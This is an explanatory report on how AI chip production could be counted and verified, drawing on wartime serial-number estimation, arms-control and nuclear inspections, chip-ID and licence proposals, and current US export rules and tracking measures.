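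Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates when someone is hiding units. The first estimate for the V-2 rocket was at least 670, but Germany had made 1,900. Many of the missing rockets were experimental models, which the Germans had used up in tests and numbered separately from the rockets they fired at England and Belgium. For assault guns, the analysts' estimates were 71% too low in 1942 and 62% too low in 1943, largely because people in the field had neglected to collect the markings.

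A factory that overproduces can cause the same error on purpose. If it leaves its extra units unnumbered, gives them copied numbers or starts a separate series, the formula estimates L, the number of units in the log, instead of N, the number the factory made. The German makers replaced their names with codes for security but kept numbering their products in order, because they needed the numbers to manage spare parts. A modern factory that knew about the formula would have little reason to number its extra units in the same series as the rest.

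Owners sometimes make it impossible to estimate total output from serial numbers by randomising them. NCC Group recommends this so that counterfeiters cannot guess the next valid identifier. It matters little to an owner who has the full log, but it deprives outsiders of a useful check. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) measures the effect of hiding the numbering scheme when several factories use separate ranges of numbers. With small samples, knowing the gaps between the ranges reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by several orders of magnitude. An inspector should therefore ask for the numbering rules before production starts.

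### Inspectors at the gates of missile plants

Another way to count a factory's output is to post inspectors outside and check everything that leaves. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range missiles. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the operation, describes how American inspectors set up outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in July 1988, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

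Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check vehicles at the gates, but could not enter the plant.

Votkinsk was a difficult case because it still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stage of the SS-25 closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, and the two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The inspectors therefore had the right to weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20, and to X-ray the missile inside. A year after the inspectors arrived, the X-ray system was still not ready, partly because Soviet officials had to approve the equipment.

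The Americans could also choose eight missiles a year and have their canisters opened. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and ten had been SS-20s, eight random openings would have had a 67% chance of exposing at least one. If only one had been an SS-20, the openings would have had a 90% chance of missing it, so the scans of every railcar mattered more.

The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a banned product, not checking a production total. START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, emphasized numbers more. Wasil and colleagues note that it also provided for continuous monitoring at certain facilities. At declared sites, its annex *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* gave inspectors the right to confirm the number and type of declared items and to check that there were no others.

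Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and its successor New START. The gate inspectors were only partly responsible for this record, because the two sides also used satellites, radar and other inspections. A violation might also have gone undetected.

Inspectors at a gate don't need the factory's records, because even a missile that the plant never logged has to leave on a railcar. Chips are much harder to monitor this way. If each die is 8 square centimetres and as thick as an ordinary wafer, the 12,000 hidden dies weigh about 17 kilograms and would fit in a suitcase. A hundred of them weigh less than 150 grams and could become $3 million worth of processors. A foundry also ships wafers for many customers every day, and an X-ray of a sealed box would not easily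 show whose wafers were inside.

Gate inspections make more sense where workers assemble the servers. The 12,000 processors would fill 167 racks like the 72-processor one in Shanghai, and the racks would together weigh about 250 tonnes. Inspectors could count the racks at a loading dock, as long as nobody diverted the processors to another assembler first.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use both balances and inspections. Baker explains that most countries have to declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the declared sites to measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and maintain surveillance. For each site they can calculate:

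unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The error could be 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a possible bomb. Even an honest plant could not prove from its balance alone that nobody had taken 8 kilograms.

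Seals and cameras help because they preserve a count that inspectors have already made. The IAEA's seals show whether someone has tampered with them, and each has a unique identifier, so nobody can simply swap one for another. If the seal on a store is intact, the inspectors don't have to remeasure everything inside. The owner of a chip design could have an observer seal containers of rejected dies awaiting destruction or memory stacks awaiting packaging.

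Chips come in whole units, so they can be counted exactly, unlike plutonium in a processing plant. If someone counts the good dies, the rejects and the stock, the balance of dies should be exactly zero. If the owner estimates the yield instead of counting the rejects, the balance becomes uncertain. In the example, testing 480 wafers still left a margin of 3,000 dies.

Seals and balances cannot reveal material at an undeclared site. Baker reports that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious sites, often on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failures where the stronger rules apply.

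## Proposals for a verifiable count of AI chips

Several researchers have designed accounting systems for AI chips, modelled partly on nuclear inspections, in case governments ever agree to limit AI development. The systems are still only designs, though some of their parts exist, including chip IDs and Merkle trees. Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that they knew of no central tracking of existing AI chips.

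A verifier would need to know how many AI chips exist, which ones they are and who last held each one. If a foundry made 438,000 processors and only 430,000 can be found, inspectors would know from the total that 8,000 are missing but not where to look. With a list of IDs and last holders, they can ask the companies that last held the missing chips where they went.

Hidden chips matter because every later check covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Inspectors could examine every calculation in every declared data centre without learning about a hidden one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a country that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught.

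Even the 12,000 hidden dies in the earlier example could be enough to break an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI system. It would leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI processors unmonitored, because they would need about two years to reach that limit. If 12,000 processors of the same speed worked together as efficiently, they would reach it in about a day.

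### A commitment to TSMC's chip IDs

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, Naci Cankaya makes the cheapest proposal, which is for TSMC to publish a commitment to its records of chip IDs so that nobody can alter them later without detection. The title presents the existence of these records as certain, but Cankaya infers it from industry practice.

Many chips carry an electronic chip ID (ECID), which an industry standard defined in 2013. It typically contains the wafer's lot, the wafer's number, and the die's position on the wafer. The foundry burns it into one-time-programmable fuses while testing the wafer, before the die leaves the factory. An inspector can read it by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

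A blown fuse cannot be restored, so somebody with a finished chip could spoil its ID by blowing more fuses but could not set it to a number of their choice. To do that, they would have to remove the packaging, alter the circuit with a focused ion beam and repackage the chip. Cankaya argues that a laboratory could detect the repackaging and that traces of acid should also reveal it, but found no published work demonstrating the use of acid traces for this purpose.

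These obstacles do not affect the foundry, which programs the fuses and can put the same ID into two dies. The ID is also not secret, and a cheap circuit behind the test pins of a dummy board could report any number it was given. Reading ECIDs would therefore have exposed simple dummies with borrowed stickers, but perhaps not more carefully made ones.

Under Cankaya's proposal, TSMC would put all the IDs into a Merkle tree and publish only the root, with a new root each time it added a batch. The root would commit TSMC to a count without revealing that count or the IDs, and TSMC would not disclose the size of the batches. Inspectors with security clearance could see the entries later if a government or treaty required it.

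Individual proofs would reveal slightly more than the root. For example, if a proof from a simple, balanced tree has 24 hashes, the tree has between about 8 and 17 million entries. The proof also contains the hash of a neighbouring ID. The recipient might guess that ID, because neighbouring dies have similar IDs. TSMC could prevent this by hashing a secret random number with each ID.

The commitment would mainly protect the records against insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's newest manufacturing process. Cankaya worries that an employee with similar access could help smugglers by deleting chips from the database. A published root would expose the deletion but couldn't be used to recover the entries, so TSMC would also need to keep copies of the records in several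 places.

Cankaya also wants TSMC to act early, because a record is more credible if the company committed to it before anyone had much reason to falsify it. Cankaya uses the same reasoning to answer the objection that the original record could be false. For that to happen, somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted secret production, and then pressure TSMC without outsiders or whistleblowers noticing. Cankaya calls this scenario somewhat contrived.

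The reply is convincing for chips made years ago, when few people expected anyone to count them. It is much weaker for future production, because everyone involved would know about the count. It also addresses only cheating instigated by governments. Without any government pressure, a foundry could underreport its yield to sell the surplus, or an employee could steal dies before they enter the record.

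The commitment would also cover only one company. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's market share in the most advanced logic chips for AI at around 90%, but note that China has its own emerging supply chain. In the Huawei case, a complete TSMC record could still have listed the wrong customer.

### Tracing and recognising individual chips

Cankaya points to a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin for tracing chips, in which each company in the supply chain signs a chip's ID when it sends or receives the chip. For example, the foundry signs that it sent a die to an OSAT, and the OSAT signs that it received the die. The OSAT and the server maker then do the same. If a chip goes missing, the last signature shows which company to question.

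The records would be small. The signatures for 438,000 processors would take up about 280 megabytes, assuming five handovers per processor, two signatures per handover and 64 bytes per signature.

Signed handovers work well when one company blames another for missing dies. An OSAT that signed for 450,000 dies cannot later claim that the foundry sent only 438,000. But if the foundry secretly sends 12,000 unlogged dies to a second packaging company, neither company has a reason to sign for them. A buyer can also sign truthfully for a delivery and then break its promise about where the goods will stay. In the Super Micro case, the company in Southeast Asia could have signed for every server that prosecutors say went on to China.

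Fab Forensics, an older idea, would print records of the manufacturing process on the chips themselves. An inspector could then compare a chip with the foundry's log even if the sales records were missing. To hide an extra production run, the foundry would have to print false records on the chips, which is more work than leaving the run out of its log. But the foundry also controls the printing, so it could give an extra chip the same record as a legitimate one.

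A fingerprint based on a chip's physical variations is harder to copy. An inspector might be able to tell two GPUs apart by running a test program and measuring their timing or power use, which could expose two that carry the same ID. However, someone would first have to measure every genuine chip, and the fingerprint would have to stay recognisable as the chip aged and its temperature changed. If the foundry made the first measurements, it could leave its extra chips out of the fingerprint list as well as the log.

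Scher and Thiergart prefer to identify each chip by a private key or by a circuit that derives a number from the chip's physical variations, because an ordinary serial number would not withstand a determined adversary. They note that many AI chips already have some version of such an identity, but that nobody knows how well it would resist an attack by a state.

### How the treaty designs would count production

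An appendix to Baker's 2023 paper on nuclear verification describes a hypothetical agreement in which states declare all their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Baker does not recommend this agreement but uses it to show that inspectors could count chips mainly with methods that have worked for nuclear weapons and materials.

| How a state could obtain uncounted chips | How inspectors could detect it |
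|---|---|
| Underreport the output of declared machines | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of materials bought, monitoring at the gates |
| Hide extra machines in a declared factory | Searches, checks of the building against its plans, records of machines bought |
| Build a secret factory | Satellites, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
| Remove chips from a declared data centre or warehouse | Random checks of chip IDs, cameras |
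| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction site |

The instruments in the first row would be good at detecting an unlogged production run, because extra wafers need extra machine time, but they would not detect working dies that the foundry reported as scrap.

Baker also anticipates that when inspectors ask to see certain chips, a warehouse could falsely claim that it has just shipped them. To prevent this, Baker suggests that warehouses and data centres keep chips for a minimum period before sending them on.

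The cost of random checks looks manageable. Baker estimates that even in a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, inspectors would have to examine only 58,000 to 580,000 a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. But this assumes that they can check a factory's output without interrupting production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

The MIRI draft treaty goes further and would make production monitoring compulsory. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a monitored data centre. They would also monitor high-bandwidth memory production, which would let them compare the numbers of processors and memory stacks. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

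One of its rules could close the scrap loophole. Broken or defective chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. If negotiators applied this rule to dies that failed at the foundry, the foundry would have to hand over every reject for destruction or explain where it was.

The draft is much vaguer about how inspectors would count. It leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to annexes that negotiators would have to write. Taiwan is another difficulty, because most AI chips come from there and few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the inspectors and the United States.

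Aarne and Petrie have the most detailed plan for overseeing a factory, but its main purpose is to protect a security device. They propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a secure processor checks what an AI chip is doing and a tamper-resistant enclosure protects both the processor and the chip. Rival countries would have to trust the secure processor, so each major bloc would keep a representative in the factory. The manufacturing machines could also be locked so that they can't produce a different design without permission from an international body.

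After manufacture, a separate organisation would test the secure processors. Processors would be assigned to laboratories at random, and finished devices to customers at random, so a factory that managed to produce a compromised batch could not steer it to a friendly laboratory or a chosen buyer. These measures would make it hard to introduce a compromised device but would not reveal devices that the factory kept back. To detect those, Aarne and Petrie rely on registers of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and manufacturing equipment, with random inspections of each.

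Baker and colleagues (2025) write less about factories. They propose checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, and also using whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These additional sources make sense for detecting hidden production, because a factory that can falsify its database still needs people to run the machines, and some of them may reveal what it makes.

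Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon governments could introduce measures like these:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Chip identities that can be verified | High | 1–3 years |
| Tracking of raw materials and components | Medium | 1–3 years |
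| Licences added to existing chips by a firmware update | Medium | 1–3 years |
| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |

A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacles. They assume that governments around the world would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they admit is very optimistic. They also have low confidence in most of the estimates. The estimate for factory inspections seems especially generous. At Votkinsk, the American inspectors still had no working X-ray system a year after they arrived, even though they only had to recognise missiles.

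### Chips that need a licence to run

Another approach is to make uncounted chips useless. Each AI chip would need a licence, a signed message that lets that particular chip run for a fixed time or a fixed number of calculations. Scher and Thiergart note that the chip would not need an internet connection, because somebody could bring the licence on a portable drive.

Suppose a regulator renews the licences of 438,000 registered processors every 90 days. The foundry's 12,000 extra processors are not on the register, so they receive no licences and do not run. A licence can also stop a processor that somebody diverts later, which a lock that the owner opens once at the factory cannot do. If a registered processor disappears from a warehouse, the regulator can refuse to renew its licence, and the processor stops within 90 days.

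Whether this works against a dishonest foundry depends on where the circuit that checks the licence is located. Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare several locations in *Part II* of their series on flexHEGs. A circuit built into the AI chip itself is in every die made from the same mask, including those that the foundry hides. If workers add the circuit later as a separate component, someone could take unlogged dies before that step and build processors without it.

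Firmware would be the quickest place to add a licence, because existing chips could receive it as an update. But the licence would depend on whatever security those chips already have. Scher and Thiergart think such licences are very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state, though security cameras might reveal it.

Each chip also needs an identity that nobody can copy, because otherwise a single licence could run both a registered chip and an unregistered one.

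Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips are good enough. They mention that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Much of the stronger technology also has yet to be built. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne listed a trustworthy secure processor and a tamper-evident enclosure as future projects. They estimated that manufacturers would take one to four years to add the circuits to all leading AI chips, and that replacing older chips at the frontier of AI development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started that month, the replacement would be complete between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

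Licences also give power to whoever signs them, and a country would be reluctant to buy chips that a rival could switch off in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each country issues its own licences from a small, known set of chips, while the other side monitors all communication with those chips. The other side could then count the licences without being able to block them.

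### A state that controls the foundry

A licence cannot restrict a chip built without the licence circuit. A government that controls a foundry can order a version of the chip that leaves the circuit out, or one with a hidden second key that lets the government sign its own licences. Aarne and Petrie accept that no technical mechanism would prevent a country with its own chip industry from making AI chips without their device.

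The cost of a redesign and new masks, like the cost of removing a lock, would probably not deter a government. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement.

Examining finished chips might not help, because the government would keep the unlicensed version away from inspectors, who would have to detect its production by monitoring machines, materials and people. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locked chips provide assurance only after someone has found the chip factories, and perhaps the older chips too. Licences therefore cannot replace a production count when the suspected cheat has its own foundry.

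A change to the masks would normally be hard to keep secret. One person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would know about it, because the software requires approvals and several people have to sign off. A government could restrict the work to a small group of vetted staff, but it would then have to keep the secret for as long as the chips were in use.

A secret factory would be harder still. Scher and colleagues note that only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and that two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. A secret batch in a legitimate factory seems the greater danger, because the factory already has the machines and trained staff, and deliveries of materials arouse no suspicion. Inspectors who looked only for secret factories could miss it.

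Licences are therefore more useful against smugglers, thieves and companies that overproduce for profit. In a treaty between the United States and China, they would help control exported chips but would not show whether either country was secretly making its own.

### Chips made before the log began

Even a perfect production log that started tomorrow would leave out the millions of chips already made. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. A census that found 95% of four million chips would miss 200,000.

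Whether anyone could find those 200,000 chips depends on how widely their owners spread them. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and the missing chips would fill 200 of these. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

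Cankaya's proposal is particularly helpful for older chips because they already contain their IDs. If TSMC has kept its archive, it could commit to years of past production at once. Inspectors could then compare the IDs in that commitment with those of the chips they found in data centres and identify each missing chip. Some of the missing chips would have failed years ago and been scrapped without any record, so a missing ID would justify an inquiry but wouldn't prove that someone was hiding a working chip.

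Aarne and Petrie expect a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few large companies hold most AI chips and must keep records for export controls. They are more cautious about governments, which could pressure companies to falsify those records, and they think it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists. TSMC's archive would help here too, because its list of chips would not come from the government under suspicion.

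The MIRI draft would give countries 120 days to find all groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, move them to declared sites and register them. To find the chips, governments could use sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which countries declare sites above 100,000 H100s within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. Inspectors would have less to check at first, but anyone with a smaller site would have more time to hide it.

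Inspectors also have to decide which chips count as AI chips. Aarne and Petrie say that Nvidia's best gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre products, but they would probably exempt gaming GPUs because there are too few for a large secret stockpile and anyone buying up a large share would attract attention. The exemption would make the census much easier but leave small groups of capable chips uncounted.

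New chips soon provide most of the world's computing power, so a hidden stock from 2023 becomes a smaller share of the total. But the hidden chips can also do more as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. An agreement that covers only the most powerful AI systems can eventually ignore the hidden chips, but one that bans a fixed level of capability cannot, because better algorithms bring the chips' owner closer to that level every year.

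### Starting at the foundry or the data centre

The best argument for starting the count at the foundry is that few factories make the chips. Fewer than 20 make the most advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. Chips are hard to track once they leave. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. Most data-centre electricity goes to ordinary computing, so power use alone would not show which buildings held AI chips.

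Better methods for training one AI system across several sites strengthen this argument. If 20 sites with 5,000 processors each can do the work of one site with 100,000, inspectors can no longer concentrate on the largest buildings. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from production rather than relying on finding secret data centres, although they would monitor data centres too.

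Most AI chips are already in data centres, and a new system at the foundry would not count them. Inspectors at a data centre can count working processors without relying on the foundry's records, and can test each processor to confirm its identity. Two rival governments could also let each other inspect their data centres without first agreeing on access to TSMC's factories. Somebody would also have to compare a foundry's log with real chips to verify it.

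TSMC could publish a commitment without waiting for a treaty or inspectors, so it makes sense to begin there. Every month of delay leaves another month of production in records that an insider can still alter. The first inspectors would probably be more useful at the largest data centres, where they could count many existing chips quickly and check their IDs against TSMC's list. For new chips, monitoring at the foundry matters more, because a hidden batch is easier to catch before its owner divides it among 20 ordinary-looking buildings. If inspectors at a data centre found a TSMC chip whose ID was missing from the committed list, they would have a strong reason to demand access to the factory that made it.

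## What governments and chip makers require now

As of early December 2026, none of the main American rules on AI chips requires a foundry to prove how many chips it makes or to publish a commitment to their chip IDs. The rules mostly cover what kind of chip a foundry makes, who designed it, where it goes and who uses it. The usual evidence is a company's own statement. Nvidia has begun to require some customers to run software that reports where its processors are.

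### The foundry due diligence rule

American export controls on AI chips depend on performance. The main limit is equivalent to 300 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, but a slower chip can also be controlled if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. A foundry can't easily tell whether a customer's chip is over the limit. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the layout file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, foundries had struggled to detect customers who misdescribed their designs. In one such failure, TSMC dies reached Huawei, reportedly through an order from Sophgo.

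In January 2025 the US Commerce Department stopped letting foundries rely on the customer's word alone. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, a foundry or OSAT that wants to export a chip follows these steps:

1. It checks whether the chip is advanced logic. This means a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with transistors that rise above the surface instead of lying flat.
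2. If so, the company must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres.
3. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence from a trusted designer, from the foundry's own packaging line or from an approved OSAT.
4. If it can't, it must meet every licence requirement that applies to controlled AI chips.

The rule spells out what each source of evidence has to provide:

- A trusted designer supplies a data sheet or statement showing that the chip's performance is below the limits. The bureau approved 33 designers by name, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Others can be "authorised" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no parent company in China or another restricted country, and agree to provide information for the foundry's reports.
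- A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved OSAT that packages the chip attests to the same thing. The original list had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Fabrinet and TSMC.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The rule's wording gives no higher limit for 2028.)

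The company estimates the transistor count of each advanced logic die by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. It then adds the estimates for all such dies in the package.

Suppose an Israeli company that is not on the approved list orders a chip for car cameras. The die measures 250 square millimetres, and the process fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre. The process is finer than 16 nanometres, so the presumption applies. The designer's own data sheet cannot rebut it, because Israeli designers do not qualify as authorised. The foundry sends the dies to ASE, which calculates that each one has 250 × 100 million = 25 billion transistors. This is below the limit, so ASE's statement rebuts the presumption.

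If the customer asks ASE to put two of these dies in one package, the total is 50 billion and the presumption stands. The bureau worried that customers would do this, ordering dies just under the limit and having another company combine them. A single 800-square-millimetre AI processor die would come to 80 billion.

The formula can overstate the transistor count, because designers rarely fill a die as densely as the process allows. For a die of 350 square millimetres, the formula gives 35 billion transistors, but the die may contain 28 billion. In that case, the company can use design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

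This calculation is a good test of what type of chip the foundry is making. The foundry knows its own process and can measure the die, so a customer's false data sheet does not change the result. Anyone who later takes a chip apart can measure the die too. But the calculation does not measure how many chips the foundry makes, because it would be the same for 1,000 chips as for 100,000.

Apart from these measurements, the main reason to trust an attestation is that the government vets the company making it. Officials consider the company's record on export controls, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion, and they can suspend the company or remove it from the list. A company that applies for approval must keep its records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The bureau chose the first OSATs itself, using public and government information, so those companies did not have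 to make that promise in an application. The rule does not require the chip to produce a signed statement or an outsider to take routine measurements.

### Quantities in the foundry's reports

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry that makes controlled chips for an authorised designer must file a report every three months giving the designer's name, the products and the number sold to that designer. It must also complete a questionnaire about the customer, including whether the company lacks a website, whether the order is too big for a company of its size, and whether a freight company is the final destination. If any answer is "yes", the foundry must resolve the problem before going ahead.

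These reports would be a poor way to count production because they leave out chips from approved designers, including Nvidia. The bureau says it may demand reports from approved companies that raise security concerns, but it does not do so routinely.

The reports also cover only units sold to the designer. A foundry that hides 12,000 good dies as scrap has not sold them to the designer, so it can leave them out and still report truthfully. The rule does not require the number of wafers started, the number of rejected dies or any chip IDs. The bureau expected its new notices and reports to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 14 minutes per submission, which is far less time than an audit of a foundry's yield would take.

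### Objections and present status

Companies had asked for clearer guidance on checking performance, and the transistor limit gave them a simple number. They complain mostly about cost and exclusion. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing on the latest changes by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a significant compliance burden across the supply chain. The firm expects immediate disruption for designers that the bureau has not already approved in countries such as Israel.

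The rule's status also became confusing within months. If the presumption was not rebutted, a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence worldwide. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce that regulation's new requirements, so a foundry might have concluded that the presumption no longer mattered for most destinations. National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes industry-wide confusion over the policy. A year after the announcement, the bureau clarified that exporters had needed licences throughout to supply companies headquartered in China, even at sites elsewhere.

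Unlisted designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, authorised status was to last only 180 days from the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries.

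The presumption is still in force and is now stricter. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Holland & Knight, left foundries and OSATs with fewer ways to rebut the presumption. They also need a licence to transfer certain controlled chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The Israeli camera chip passed under the 2025 text, but its maker would have to check it again under the new rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments, so the details may change.

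### Sales caps and remote users

One American rule does set a quantity. In January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed Nvidia to sell H200 processors to vetted Chinese customers, on condition that an outside reviewer examined the chips before export. Newsday reported that China could import no more than 50% of the number sold to American customers. An official checking this cap needs the sales totals for both countries, and Nvidia holds the records behind them. Neither total includes hidden or unsold processors. Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland.

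The November 2026 rule counts computing power instead of chips. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power over the internet. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s running at full power. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its processors among buildings.

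The rule mainly concerns the buyer and the buyer's customers. An exporter must find out how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and a refusal to explain counts against the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that, in the bureau's view, supplying chips for such remote services has been illegal since 2023. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

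Malaysia may produce figures that are more useful for counting GPUs. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Investigators could compare the disclosed imports with Nvidia's sales and with customs records. If a shipment of GPUs was declared as storage equipment, it would be missing from the customs figures for GPUs but would appear in the data centre's disclosure, provided the data centre reported honestly.

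### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for improving enforcement.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to or move within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

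The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure and need not be inside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip as possibilities. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chip makers would have to report credible information about diversion.

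These options would produce different evidence. A signal can show where a chip is, but not how many others exist. An inspector can count the chips at one site and read their IDs, but needs a list of what should be there. A company attestation may only repeat the company's own records.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without making them random or unannounced. The criticism is fair, because smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared dummy servers before an official check. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise visits, which the text does not forbid.

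The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Foster has a reason to present the bill as practical. But Nvidia soon afterwards required some customers to use similar software, which makes his account more believable.

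Congress had not passed the bill as of 4 December 2026. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, and that he was the last lawmaker whose agreement it needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law. Another measure in the same package would block sales of Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months.

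### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs a program on its servers, and the program sends data such as temperature, power use and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can see its processors on a dashboard, grouped by site. Nvidia says the program only reads data and cannot switch a processor off.

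The system can also check a processor's identity. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the system supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and offers cryptographic attestation for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Such attestation normally works like the random-number test that could have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, except that the chip also signs a description of its configuration. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

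The system can estimate which country a processor is in from how long messages take to travel between the processor and Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report cited in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a processor answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,600 kilometres there and back, so the processor is within 800 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it faster than light allows, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the processor is nearby. A slow reply may only mean a bad connection.

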